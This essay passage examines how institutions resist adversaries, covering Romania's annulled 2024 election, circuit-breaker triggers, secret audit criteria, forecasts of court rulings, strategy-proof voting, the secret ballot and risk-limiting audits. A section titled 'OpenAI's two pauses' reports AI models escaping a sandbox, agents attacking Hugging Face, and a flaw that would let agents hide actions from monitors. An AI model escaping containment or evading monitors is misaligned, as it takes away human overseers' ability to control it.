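On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had trailed well behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence documents from the Supreme Council of National Defence. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had begun voting in it, the Court annulled the entire election.

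According to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, the documents described covert online campaigns for Georgescu, foreign interference and illegal campaign funding. The online campaigns included a network of some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active about two weeks before the vote. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Because the documents were intelligence summaries, outsiders could not check much of the underlying evidence. The documents also did not establish how many votes the campaign had changed. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy told Brussels Signal (2025) that they contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". By then, the European Court of Human Rights had rejected Georgescu's appeal against the annulment.

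The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, then considered when a court may cancel an election. It said that this power should be exceptional and clearly regulated, according to Lupășteanu's *The power of constitutional courts to invalidate elections should be limited* (2025). The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) states that the commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case or the Court's decision. In *Venice Commission*, the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH still read the commission's report as showing that the annulment violated several democratic standards, and Romania Insider thought that the ruling breached most of the report's principles.

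The outgoing president stayed in office past the scheduled end of his term and resigned in February under pressure from the opposition. In March, the election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the Court upheld their decision. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed Georgescu, won the new first round on 4 May 2025 with about 41%. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May with about 54%.

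Critics argue that cancelling the vote damaged trust in elections more than the TikTok campaign had, while supporters reply that Romanians could not have trusted a president elected that way either. The election figures give only indirect evidence. Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% in November, so Simion's 41% in the rerun suggests a small backlash at most, and the economy could also explain it. First-round turnout was about 53% both times, and it rose to about 65% in the run-off. Romanians evidently still thought voting was worthwhile, although anger at the institutions that run elections can also raise turnout.

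The Court's supporters can argue that it acted just in time, because removing an elected president would have been far harder. But it had already confirmed the result, the public could not fully verify the evidence it relied on, and it had no published rule for how much interference justifies cancelling a vote. A hostile state that mainly wanted Romanians to distrust their elections could have gained whether its favoured candidate won or the Court cancelled the vote.

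### OpenAI's two pauses

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

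OpenAI paused frontier model training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

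OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own findings the day before. In a pilot review earlier that year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

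A stock exchange can halt traders against their will, but OpenAI had to halt itself, at its own expense, and it also judged when the danger had passed. Its two pauses show that a company will sometimes halt itself without an outside trigger. They give little reason to expect the same from a company that a rival is about to overtake, or from one whose monitors have missed the escape.

### Staying under the trigger, or tripping it

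An adversary that knows a trigger can stop just short of it. If it keeps exactly 1,200 applications waiting at the licensing agency, the clock never stops, and the staff have to work too fast to look closely at anything. It can also set off the trigger on purpose, like the plant owner who floods the agency to keep an old licence in force. Designers have proposed several ways to make both tactics harder.

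One is to hide the exact trigger. Suppose an adversary gains in proportion to how far it pushes some measure, and loses everything if it trips the breaker. With a published trigger of 7, it pushes to just under 7. Now suppose a computer secretly draws a new trigger between 5 and 9 every morning, with every value equally likely. Pushing to a level $x$ in that range succeeds with probability $(9-x)/4$, so the average gain is

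$$\frac{x\,(9-x)}{4},$$

which is 5 at $x=5$, 4.5 at $x=6$ and 3.5 at $x=7$. The adversary does best to stop at 5. A fixed trigger of 5 would restrain it equally well, but would halt the process every time an innocent fluctuation reached 6, whereas the random trigger would do so only a quarter of the time.

The benefit disappears if tripping the breaker does the adversary little harm, since it can then keep trying. A random trigger also doesn't stop an adversary that wants a halt, because pushing to 9 always causes one. And honest people can no longer plan around the rule. Winkelmann (2025) describes the opposite trade-off in S&P 500 futures, where the drawback of simple, transparent breaker rules is that prices systematically overshoot when news trips them.

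Designers can also change what the trigger measures. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trigger based on volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. In *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023), trading halts when liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb orders, runs low. After August 2015, the asset manager BlackRock (2015) proposed halting the whole market when enough individual securities had halted, which would have detected that morning's disorder despite the stale index. The industry members of the MWCB Working Group preferred an index to any single traded product because a temporary imbalance of orders can move one product's price. For the same reason, an index of 500 companies would be harder for an adversary to push past the trigger threshold.

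Combining signals can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of three signals catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. If any two of them trigger a halt, the breaker catches 97.2% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.12% of ordinary days. As with duplicated agencies, these figures hold only if the signals fail independently. An adversary that can fake two of the signals can cause a halt, and one that can suppress two can prevent it.

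Automatic expiry limits the gain from tripping a breaker on purpose. If a halt lasts 15 minutes and can happen only once a day, nobody can use it to freeze a market for a week. Expiry matters even more with emergency powers, where officials may benefit from never restoring normal government. But automatic expiry ends a measure whether or not the problem has gone away. In China, the first halt expired on schedule and the market closed again within seven minutes.

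### Noticing in time

A circuit breaker can offer a guarantee that holds however intelligent the adversary is. If the licensing agency counts applications accurately and the approval clock stops when the count gets too high, nobody can get an application approved unread. But the guarantee covers only what the breaker measures. An adversary that understands the agency better than its staff do would write each application so that a tired reader approves it, and would send too few to stop the clock.

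A mandatory delay needs no trigger, so an adversary can't hide from it or set it off. But it helps only if somebody discovers the problem before the delay ends. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each day of noticing that an adversary has captured a decision. With a 30-day delay, the adversary escapes notice 21% of the time, and with a one-year delay it almost never does. If a more intelligent adversary hides its work so well that the daily chance falls to 0.1%, it escapes notice 97% of the time over 30 days, 69% of the time over a year, and almost half the time over two years.

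## Secret criteria and official discretion

Officials can protect their decisions from an adversary by not letting anyone know exactly how they will decide, as when they hide a circuit breaker's trigger. They can set criteria in advance and keep them secret, as the US Internal Revenue Service does with the formula it uses to pick tax returns for audit. Or they can set no precise criteria and judge each case as it arises. Both methods make decisions harder to predict without using a lottery.

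### Telling people what the test will cover

Jeremy Bentham recommended this kind of secrecy for civil service exams in 1830. He argued that candidates who can't tell which parts of a subject will come up have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, collect later cases of people gaming published criteria. U.S. News publishes the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. Some schools have cut their full-time intake to raise its median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. After English hospitals gamed a published list of performance indicators, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed in 2004 that assessors be less transparent and more random.

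Secrecy can also backfire. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) shows this by comparing students to speeding drivers. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine a driver 100 euros for each watched mile on which he speeds. If they hide, speeding costs him an average of 10 euros a mile. A driver who gains 5 euros a mile from speeding will then slow down everywhere, but he would slow down for only 10 miles if he knew where the police were. A driver who gains 20 euros a mile will speed along the whole road if the police hide, so they do better to tell him where they are and slow him down for 10 miles. By the same reasoning, teachers should publish the exact requirements for students who find learning hard and stay vague with students who learn easily.

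*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best to concentrate their officers in occasional random crackdowns instead of spreading them thinly. Thinly spread hidden checks likewise won't deter an adversary with a great deal to gain from one decision unless the penalty is very large.

### Hidden weights

An agency can also measure everything it cares about but keep secret how much each measurement will count, a case that Ederer and colleagues analyse. Suppose an agency pays a plant manager according to two scores, one for clean emissions and one for fire safety, and wants him to work on both. He finds one task easier, and only he knows which. If the agency publishes equal weights, he puts all his effort into the easier task. The agency can't fix this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know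 which task is harder. If it offers a choice of contracts that each pay fixed rates per point, at least one type of manager will choose a contract that lets him neglect a task.

Now suppose that only one score will count, at $\beta$ euros a point, and that the manager must work without knowing which. He spends $e$ hours on the easier task and $h$ hours on the harder one, and each hour adds about a point to that task's score. An hour on the harder task tires him as much as $\lambda$ hours on the easier one, so the effort costs him the equivalent of $\tfrac{1}{2}(e+\lambda h)^2$ euros. The number $r$ measures how much he dislikes risk. If the two scores are equally likely to count, and he does some work on both, his best choice satisfies

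$$e+\lambda h=\frac{\beta}{1+\lambda}, \qquad e-h=\frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}.$$

With $\beta=90$, $\lambda=1.25$ and $r=0.0005$, he spends about 20.5 hours on the easier task and 15.6 on the harder one. He balances his effort as a kind of insurance, since he then earns similar amounts whichever score counts. Under published equal weights that led him to exert the same total effort, he would spend 40 hours on the easier task and none on the harder one.

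A manager who hardly minds risk doesn't need the insurance, so if $r$ were a tenth as large, he would again spend every hour on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that the agency is then worse off with hidden weights, because it has to pay him extra for bearing the risk and gets no better balance in return. Published weights are also better for the agency if it doesn't value balance enough, or if it already knows which task he finds easier.

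A large adversary has little reason to mind risk. If a company owns 500 plants and the agency chooses the weights separately for each, the company can tell every manager to neglect the harder task. The score for that task will count at about half the plants, but the company's total income will be nearly certain. The model also assumes that the manager can't tell which score will count. If he can predict the agency's choice, he will put all his effort into the task that counts.

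### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice between precise and vague criteria. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes what the law forbids before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court to decide that afterwards. An adversary can search a rule for gaps and go exactly as far as it allows, but a standard has no exact limit. David Weisbach argued in 2000 that vagueness can therefore reduce the gaming of tax rules, as Ederer and colleagues note.

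In 1928, Evelyn Gregory wanted to take ownership of shares that her company held without paying the tax on a dividend. Her company transferred the shares to a new company, which gave them to her and dissolved six days after it was created. These steps met the tax statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation, which would have reduced her tax. The US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose.

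A *general anti-avoidance rule* writes this approach into statute and, despite its name, is a standard. Under Britain's 2013 version, the tax authority can cancel the tax benefit of arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, but it must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. An adviser who finds a gap in the tax code can't be sure that his client will keep the money.

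Standards can cover moves that their drafters never imagined, whereas random inspections reach only the sites on a list. Standards also leave honest taxpayers somewhat unsure what the law requires. An adversary facing a standard has to study the judge or panel that applies it, rather than the text of a rule. If he models officials better than they model one another, he may prefer the standard, and every published decision gives him more to learn from.

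### Threats that leave something to chance

Uncertainty can also make a threat more believable. In his 1960 work on nuclear strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling described a threat that "leaves something to chance." A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a blockaded city, because doing so would be suicidal. But it can send troops into the area, which creates a credible risk of a war that neither side chose. If the rival would gain 10 from the blockade and lose 1,000 in a war, a 1% risk of war is enough to deter it.

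A regulator could use a milder version. Suppose it would never close the only plant that makes a vital medicine, and the plant's owner knows this. If a third safety breach automatically sends the case to a court that the regulator doesn't control, the owner faces a real risk of closure. This works only if the owner can't predict the court better than the regulator can. If he can tell that the judges will spare the plant, the threat no longer restrains him, but the regulator may still rely on it.

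### Secrets that have to last

Kerckhoffs's principle counts against any of these defences that depends on keeping the same secret for years. Employees who know an audit formula retire or take jobs with tax advisers. Outsiders can also discover it by experiment. Suppose a tax office audits every company whose claimed expenses exceed a secret limit between 0 and 100,000 euros. An adversary with several shell companies claims 50,000 through the first. If no audit follows, the limit must be higher, so he claims 75,000 through the second. Each claim halves the range, and after ten he knows the limit to within 100 euros. Random audits would slow him down, but he could repeat his tests.

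Computer engineers have long used a defence of this kind. Many attacks on software work only if the attacker knows where parts of a program sit in the computer's memory. *Address-space randomisation* places those parts at random, so an attack prepared on one machine will usually crash the program on another. This made attacks harder, but how much harder depended on how many places the computer could choose from. On older, 32-bit machines, some parts of memory had as few as 256 possible positions, so an attacker could keep guessing. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, broke into a web server that used the defence in 216 seconds on average.

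Newer, 64-bit machines have about 270 million possible positions for the same part of memory, too many to guess in practice. But attackers can instead look for flaws that reveal a location, and a single leaked address can let them work out where much of the rest of the program is. An agency's secret usually has far fewer possible values. If an agency could plausibly stress any one of 12 performance measures this year, an adversary has only 12 possibilities to consider, even without a leak.

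### People who try to be random

An official who relies on her own judgement has to supply any unpredictability herself, and psychologists have found that people are bad at this. People asked to make up a series of coin tosses typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. An inspector who chooses between two plants in this way returns to yesterday's plant only 40% of the time, so an operator who switches off the filter is less likely to be caught on the day after a visit.

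Practice and high stakes make people somewhat better at acting randomly. In 2001, the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in championship tennis matches. Servers won points about as often when serving to one side as to the other, as minimax theory predicts, but they switched the direction of their serves too often for their choices to be random. In 1986, the psychologist Allen Neuringer reported that people could learn to produce sequences that passed several statistical tests of randomness if he gave them feedback on those tests. An adversary with a better model could still look for patterns that the tests didn't cover.

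### Predicting judges

Anyone who wants to exploit a vague standard has to predict how judges will apply it, and judges don't try to act randomly. The 2004 article *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* describes an early contest to predict every case in the American Supreme Court's term that began in October 2002. A statistical model that used six general facts about each case predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while legal experts predicted 59%. Digital Trends reports that a later algorithm correctly predicted 70.2% of the Court's decisions between 1816 and 2015. Always predicting a win for the side that brings the appeal would do nearly as well, since Feldman (2026) puts that side's historical success rate at 66% or more.

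Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo predicted justices' votes without considering what the cases were about. According to *DRAssist* (2025), they correctly predicted 83% of individual votes from past voting patterns and the votes of the other eight justices in the same case. Outsiders don't know those eight votes before a ruling, so this was not a forecast. But an adversary who already knew how most of a panel would vote could apply the method to the remaining members.

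More recent tests give mixed results. The human players of FantasySCOTUS together predicted 76.36% of cases correctly in the term that began in October 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Repeat Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2025* (2026). Stiglitz's model scored 82% on that term, but he published his results long after the rulings, while the players had to submit their predictions beforehand. The players' score rose by 18 percentage points the following term, which suggests that some terms are much easier to predict than others.

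Language models can also be badly wrong about how the Court divides. In *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* (Next Big Idea Club), the legal analyst Sarah Isgur describes giving a popular model the briefs from every case in the 2024–25 term. It predicted unanimous rulings in 21% of cases and 6–3 splits in 42%. In fact, 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3. She blames media coverage that describes the Court in terms of party politics. Her results are a reason to distrust general-purpose models, but an adversary with money could train his own instead.

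Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested how well a judge's general outlook predicts their votes. They had AI models score justices' past opinions on 14 questions of legal philosophy, such as whether law depends on morality. They then gave ten models a justice's average scores, without the name, and asked how that justice would answer the main question in a new case. Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent, so ignoring the scores would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 61.7%, and the best reached 71.2%. For dissenters, the models were right only 40.6% of the time, because they tended to give the Court's actual answer. They may have remembered some rulings, since all the cases dated from June 2025 or earlier. The scores therefore help predict a judge's vote, but not reliably enough to depend on in a single case.

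Judges reveal more about how they will vote when they speak at oral argument. Kirill Muzyka, who has won FantasySCOTUS twice in a row, told The Volokh Conspiracy that he makes his first prediction from the oral argument alone. He can often tell from Justice Jackson's questions how she will vote and how she will structure her opinion. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kagan ask both sides hard questions, and he misjudged a vote by each of them. Stiglitz likewise found that oral argument makes some justices much easier to predict but barely helps with others. A judge can therefore make herself somewhat harder to predict by questioning both sides equally, but forecasters can still use her past votes.

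Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* reports that Justice Sotomayor thinks the forecasts show "we're way too predictable". A judge who occasionally departed from her usual reasoning to be less predictable would face the same difficulty as the inspector, because her departures could also follow a pattern. Lower-court judges may be safer for now. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) expects predictions to depend on how much information a judge has left behind, and lower-court judges have often left less. In 2019 France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, but a hostile state could easily ignore that law.

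### Redrawing the criteria

Advocates of secrecy can reply that the criteria needn't stay secret for long. If the agency chooses new weights every year, a leak or a successful experiment helps the adversary only until the next change. If it draws the weights by lot, nobody can predict them by studying its staff. Concealment then becomes randomisation and carries its minimax guarantee. The main scheme that Ederer and colleagues study works this way, because the agency commits to a fair draw.

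Frequent redrawing helps less against an adversary who can keep guessing. With 256 equally likely secrets, he needs on average about 128 attempts if the secret never changes, since he can try them in turn, and 256 if the agency redraws after every attempt. Shacham and colleagues found that redrawing memory addresses more often likewise at most doubles the attacker's work. The agency would do better to have far more possible criteria or to penalize each wrong guess.

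Ederer and colleagues also consider an agency that chooses the weights after it has seen the scores. If only one score will count and the agency wants to pay as little as possible, it will always pick the lower one. The plant manager can predict this perfectly, but he can earn more only by raising his lower score. He balances his effort even better than he would under a random draw. The agency's discretion works here because it is predictable, so the agency could just as well publish the rule. It still has to measure everything that matters, because the manager can neglect whatever it leaves out.

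### Against a better modeller

Secret criteria work as long as the adversary can't learn them from leaks, experiments or past decisions. Secrecy may be enough against ordinary tax cheats, who won't set up ten shell companies to find the threshold for an audit. But it protects less against a more intelligent adversary, which needs fewer experiments and can detect fainter patterns.

Official discretion also gives less protection the better an adversary can predict how it will be used. Suppose an inspector chooses one of two plants to visit each day, and the company that owns both breaks the rules at one of them. If its managers notice only that she tends to alternate, they escape detection 60% of the time. If they also work out how her choice depends on the weather, her workload and her last argument with her supervisor, they might escape 90% of the time. If she chose by tossing a coin, they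 would escape half the time, however well they knew her.

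## Voting rules, secret ballots and audits that leave strategy little to gain

An inspector who tosses a coin is safe because nobody can predict the toss. Mechanism designers usually assume instead that the adversary can predict everyone's behaviour perfectly, and look for rules under which the prediction does not help it.

A procedure is *strategy-proof* if no participant can do better by misreporting what they want, whatever the others do. The last condition matters against a superior modeller because even a participant who knows exactly what the others will report gains nothing by misreporting.

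### An auction that makes forecasts useless

Suppose a government is selling a radio licence by sealed bids, and a firm values the licence at 100. If the winner pays its own bid, the firm has to bid below 100 to make a profit, and how far below depends on what its rivals bid. If it knows that the highest rival bid is 80, it can bid 81 and gain 19. If it doesn't know, it might bid 90 and gain 10, or bid 75 and lose the licence.

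In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's gain depends on its own bid and the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Firm bids 70 | Firm bids 100 | Firm bids 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The honest bid of 100 does at least as well as any other bid shown in every row. The firm's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, and a bid of 100 wins exactly when the price is below 100. A firm that knew all its rivals' bids would therefore have no reason to bid anything else.

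A strategy-proof auction doesn't guarantee the seller a good price. When New Zealand sold radio licences by second-price auction in 1990, one firm bid NZ$100,000 but paid only the second-highest bid, NZ$6.

### Three options are enough for trouble

Most political decisions have no price to adjust, which makes strategy-proofness much harder to achieve. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result in the 1970s, and Gibbard (1977) restates it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Any rule that picks one option from ranked ballots without using chance has at least one of three defects: someone can gain by misreporting, one person always gets his favourite of the possible outcomes, or at most two outcomes are possible.

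Suppose a committee of nine is choosing a lax, moderate or strict safety rule. Each member votes for one option, and the existing lax rule survives a tie. Four members want the lax rule and four want the moderate one. The ninth prefers strict to moderate and moderate to lax. If she votes honestly, lax and moderate tie at four votes each, and the lax rule stays. If she votes for moderate instead, it wins five to four. Voting dishonestly helps her only because her colleagues split that way, so a member who predicts colleagues' votes better will know better when to do it.

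With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. The adversary will then want to choose the two options. If the chair offers only the lax and strict options, and the moderates dislike strict more than lax, lax wins by eight to one.

Some computer scientists have hoped to protect voting rules by making it hard to work out which lies would succeed. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that, under the single transferable vote, working out whether one voter can gain by lying is computationally hard in the worst case. Like the protection an ordinary cipher gives, this protection weakens as the adversary's computers and methods improve. It may already be weak, because in experiments that Toby Walsh reported in 2010, a computer could almost always quickly work out how one voter could change the result by lying,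 or prove that no single voter could.

There is a better way to limit strategic voting when the options lie on a line and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. Suppose five members are setting an emissions limit, and their ideals are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90. If the limit is the average of their reports, honest reports give 48, and the member who wants 60 can get it by reporting 120. If the limit is the median, honest reports give 40. She can't raise it by reporting a higher number, and a report below 40 would only lower it.

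The median also restricts what an adversary can gain by capturing a member. If it captures the member who wants 40, it can move the limit no lower than 30 and no higher than 60, whatever number it tells her to report. But many decisions don't reduce to a single number, and whoever frames one as a number settles much of it before anyone votes.

### Voting by lottery

Gibbard then asked whether chance could help, and began with two strategy-proof schemes. In one, the single random ballot compared earlier with Venice's procedure, an official draws one ballot and adopts its first choice. A ballot matters only if the official draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome. The voter should therefore name her true favourite, and forecasting other people's votes does not help her.

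Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice has serious drawbacks. An option that 4% of voters rank first and everyone else detests wins 4% of the time. If half the voters rank A first and C last, the other half rank C first and A last, and everyone ranks B second, B never wins, even though it might be an acceptable compromise.

In Gibbard's other scheme, the official collects ranked ballots, draws two options at random, and uses the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. A voter who lies about his ranking can change the result only to the option he likes less. A compromise can win here, but only if the official draws it.

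Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof way of turning ranked ballots into a lottery is a mixture of schemes, each of which either gives one voter all the influence or limits the outcome to two fixed options. If there are at least three options, and an option must never win when everyone ranks the same other option above it, the only mixtures left are those that draw a voter by lottery and adopt that voter's first choice. He called such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

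Other results leave little hope of a more attractive lottery. Barbera (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a scheme which respects unanimity and limits the role of chance is either manipulable or dictatorial. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's theorem also rules out a strategy-proof lottery that always elects the option that would beat each rival head to head.

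Even these lotteries are strategy-proof only for voters. Suppose every voter ranks a lax rule below a moderate and a strict one. Under the random-pair scheme, the lax rule cannot win. But if an adversary nominates seven reworded copies of it, eight of the ten options are lax, and 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only lax options. The lax rule then wins 62% of the time, even though every voter honestly ranked it last.

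### Rules that don't depend on beliefs

A designer who gives up on strategy-proofness can try to write rules that work well given what participants believe about one another. In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for relying too much on such beliefs. Their models often assumed that all participants shared accurate beliefs about what the others wanted and knew, which is rarely true in practice.

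When winners pay their own bids, a bidder that can predict its rival's bid can win even if the rival values the prize more. Suppose two firms bid for a radio licence, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each firm bids half its value, so the firm with the higher value wins. Now suppose one firm values the licence at 60 and has worked out that its rival values it at 100 and will bid 50. It bids 51 and wins, although the licence was worth 40 more to the rival. In Vickrey's auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the rival would bid 100, win, and pay 60.

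Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed Wilson's criticism into a theory of *robust mechanism design* in 2005. They asked which goals a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe about each other. They showed that, in a broad class of settings, this requires that each participant would still want to report truthfully after learning everyone else's information, provided the others do too. When participants know what each outcome is worth to them without needing others' information, this condition amounts to strategy-proofness. The designer of a strategy-proof rule doesn't have to estimate how well anyone forecasts.

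Few rules pass that test when participants hold information that matters to one another, as members of a safety committee usually do. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues proved in 2006 that if each person's information has several dimensions and affects what the outcome is worth to others, even a designer who can use payments can typically achieve only rules that ignore that information.

### Two liars and a briber

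A strategy-proof rule keeps anyone from gaining by lying alone, but a group may still gain by lying together. This limit is serious in the strategy-proof rule that the economist Edward Clarke proposed for public projects in 1971. Suppose a town uses it to decide whether a chemical plant may expand. Residents state in euros how much they would gain or lose, and the expansion goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose statement changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes everyone else, according to the others' statements.

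Suppose two residents would each gain 1,000 euros from the expansion and the rest would lose 10,000 in total. If one of the two claims a gain of 20,000, the expansion goes ahead, but she owes 9,000 in tax because her claim changed the decision, so she would have done better to tell the truth. If both claim 20,000, either claim is enough on its own for the expansion to go ahead, so neither resident changed the decision and neither pays tax. An adversary with one accomplice, or two false identities, can therefore get what it wants without paying.

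Vickrey's auction has a similar weakness. If one firm values the licence at 100 and its only rival values it at 80, the first firm can pay the rival 30 to stay away. The first firm then gains 70 instead of 20, the rival gains 30 instead of nothing, and the government's revenue drops from 80 to zero.

Outside payments can also defeat an ordinary majority vote between two options, and Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 how cheap this can be. Suppose a motion would cost each member of a nine-person committee 100 euros. An adversary promises each member 101 euros for a decisive yes vote and 1 euro for any other yes vote. Each member is then 1 euro better off voting yes than voting no. If her vote is decisive, the bribe exceeds her loss by 1 euro, and if it isn't, she can't change the result but still receives 1 euro. So all nine vote yes, nobody's vote is decisive, and the adversary pays nine euros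 to pass a motion that costs the committee 900.

### Selling something the buyer can't check

Dal Bó's adversary has to know who voted yes, and the secret ballot hides this. Victoria and South Australia introduced a form of it in 1856 in which officials print identical ballots and voters mark them alone in a booth. Britain followed in 1872 and most American states between 1888 and 1896. Before then, American parties printed their own ballots, often in recognisable colours, so someone buying votes could see which ballot a voter put in the box.

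A voter in a booth can take the money and vote as she likes. Let $O$ stand for everything the buyer will ever observe. If her mark on the ballot has no effect on $O$, then

$$P(O \mid \text{she votes yes}) = P(O \mid \text{she votes no}),$$

and any payment the buyer makes on the strength of $O$ will be the same on average whichever way she votes. It therefore gives her no reason to vote yes. A superior modeller may be 95% sure how she will vote, but he formed that estimate from her past, and she can't raise her payment by marking the ballot differently. As with the one-time pad, the protection comes from missing information, which no amount of cleverness can replace.

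The condition is strict, because the published count also depends on how she voted. A nine-to-nothing result reveals how every committee member voted. A count from a village polling station reveals less, but a buyer can still pay the whole village according to the result. Miguel Rueda found in 2017 that vote buying in Colombia was more common where polling stations were smaller.

Chile offers some of the best evidence of what secrecy achieves. Parties supplied their own ballots until 1958, when the state began to print a single official one. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in 2008 that, before the change, right-wing parties did much better in places where many farm workers depended on a landlord for work and housing, and that this difference disappeared afterwards. Few other changes in Chile in those years would have affected exactly those places at exactly that time.

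Evidence from the United States shows that vote buyers adapted to the secret ballot. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser studied newspaper reports from New York, which introduced it in 1890. The reports shifted from parties paying people for their votes to parties paying opponents to stay at home. A party agent could see who turned up even if he couldn't see how they voted. Jac Heckelman estimated in 1995 that the secret ballot lowered turnout in elections for governor by about seven percentage points, which he attributed to voters who could no longer collect a bribe. Some of the drop may instead have come from voters who couldn't read and found the new ballots hard to use.

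Paying an opponent to stay at home moves the margin by one vote, whereas buying his vote moves it by two. Buying abstentions also requires the buyer to know who his opponents are. If 60% of his guesses are right, 100 payments keep 60 opponents and 40 supporters at home, a net gain of 20 votes. If 95% are right, the net gain is 90. Secrecy therefore stops an adversary with a better model of voters from enforcing vote purchases, but the adversary keeps an advantage in buying abstentions.

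A good modeller can also influence votes without seeing any ballots, by looking for people who keep their promises even when unobserved. Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter combined surveys with experimental games in Paraguay and found in 2012 that party brokers there target people who feel obliged to return a favour.

Buyers have other ways to check how someone voted. In chain voting, a buyer obtains a blank ballot, marks it, and gives it to a voter, who casts it and brings back the blank ballot officials gave her. He marks that one for the next voter. Officials can prevent this by numbering each ballot on a detachable stub and checking the number before the ballot goes into the box. A voter can also photograph her ballot, or fill in a postal ballot while the buyer watches. Estonia lets people who vote online vote again and counts only the last vote, so a buyer who watches one vote can't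 be sure it will count.

Vote buyers can use the rankings on a ballot to identify who cast it. If a voter ranks ten candidates with the buyer's candidate first, there are 362,880 ways to order the other nine. The buyer can assign each voter a different order and look for it when officials publish the ballots.

Secrecy is harder to justify for representatives than for voters. Most parliaments publish how members vote so that constituents can hold them to account, but the same record lets a briber check how a member voted.

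### Checking the count

Once nobody can link a ballot to a voter, officials can't check a suspicious result by asking people how they voted, so the count becomes an attractive target. Didi Kuo and Jan Teorell studied disputed congressional elections from 1860 to 1930 and found that vote buying and intimidation declined after states adopted the secret ballot, while fraud in registration and in the handling of ballots increased.

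A small random sample can reveal a great deal about a large count. Suppose an adversary has falsified 1% of the records of individual votes. The chance that 300 random draws miss every false record is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The figure is the same for ten thousand records or ten million, whichever ones the adversary falsified. But if it falsified only 0.1% of them, 300 draws would miss every falsified record 74% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how close the election was.

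A *risk-limiting audit* takes the closeness of the election into account. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. The limit holds whether the error came from a software bug, a careless clerk or deliberate fraud. The audit can't overturn a correct result, because only a full hand count can change the outcome.

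They describe a simple version called a ballot-polling audit. Suppose officials report that a candidate won 60% of the valid votes, and the risk limit is 10%:

1. Auditors start with a score of 1. They allow one percentage point for small errors and test a share of 59%.
2. They draw a ballot at random from all those cast, and a person reads it.
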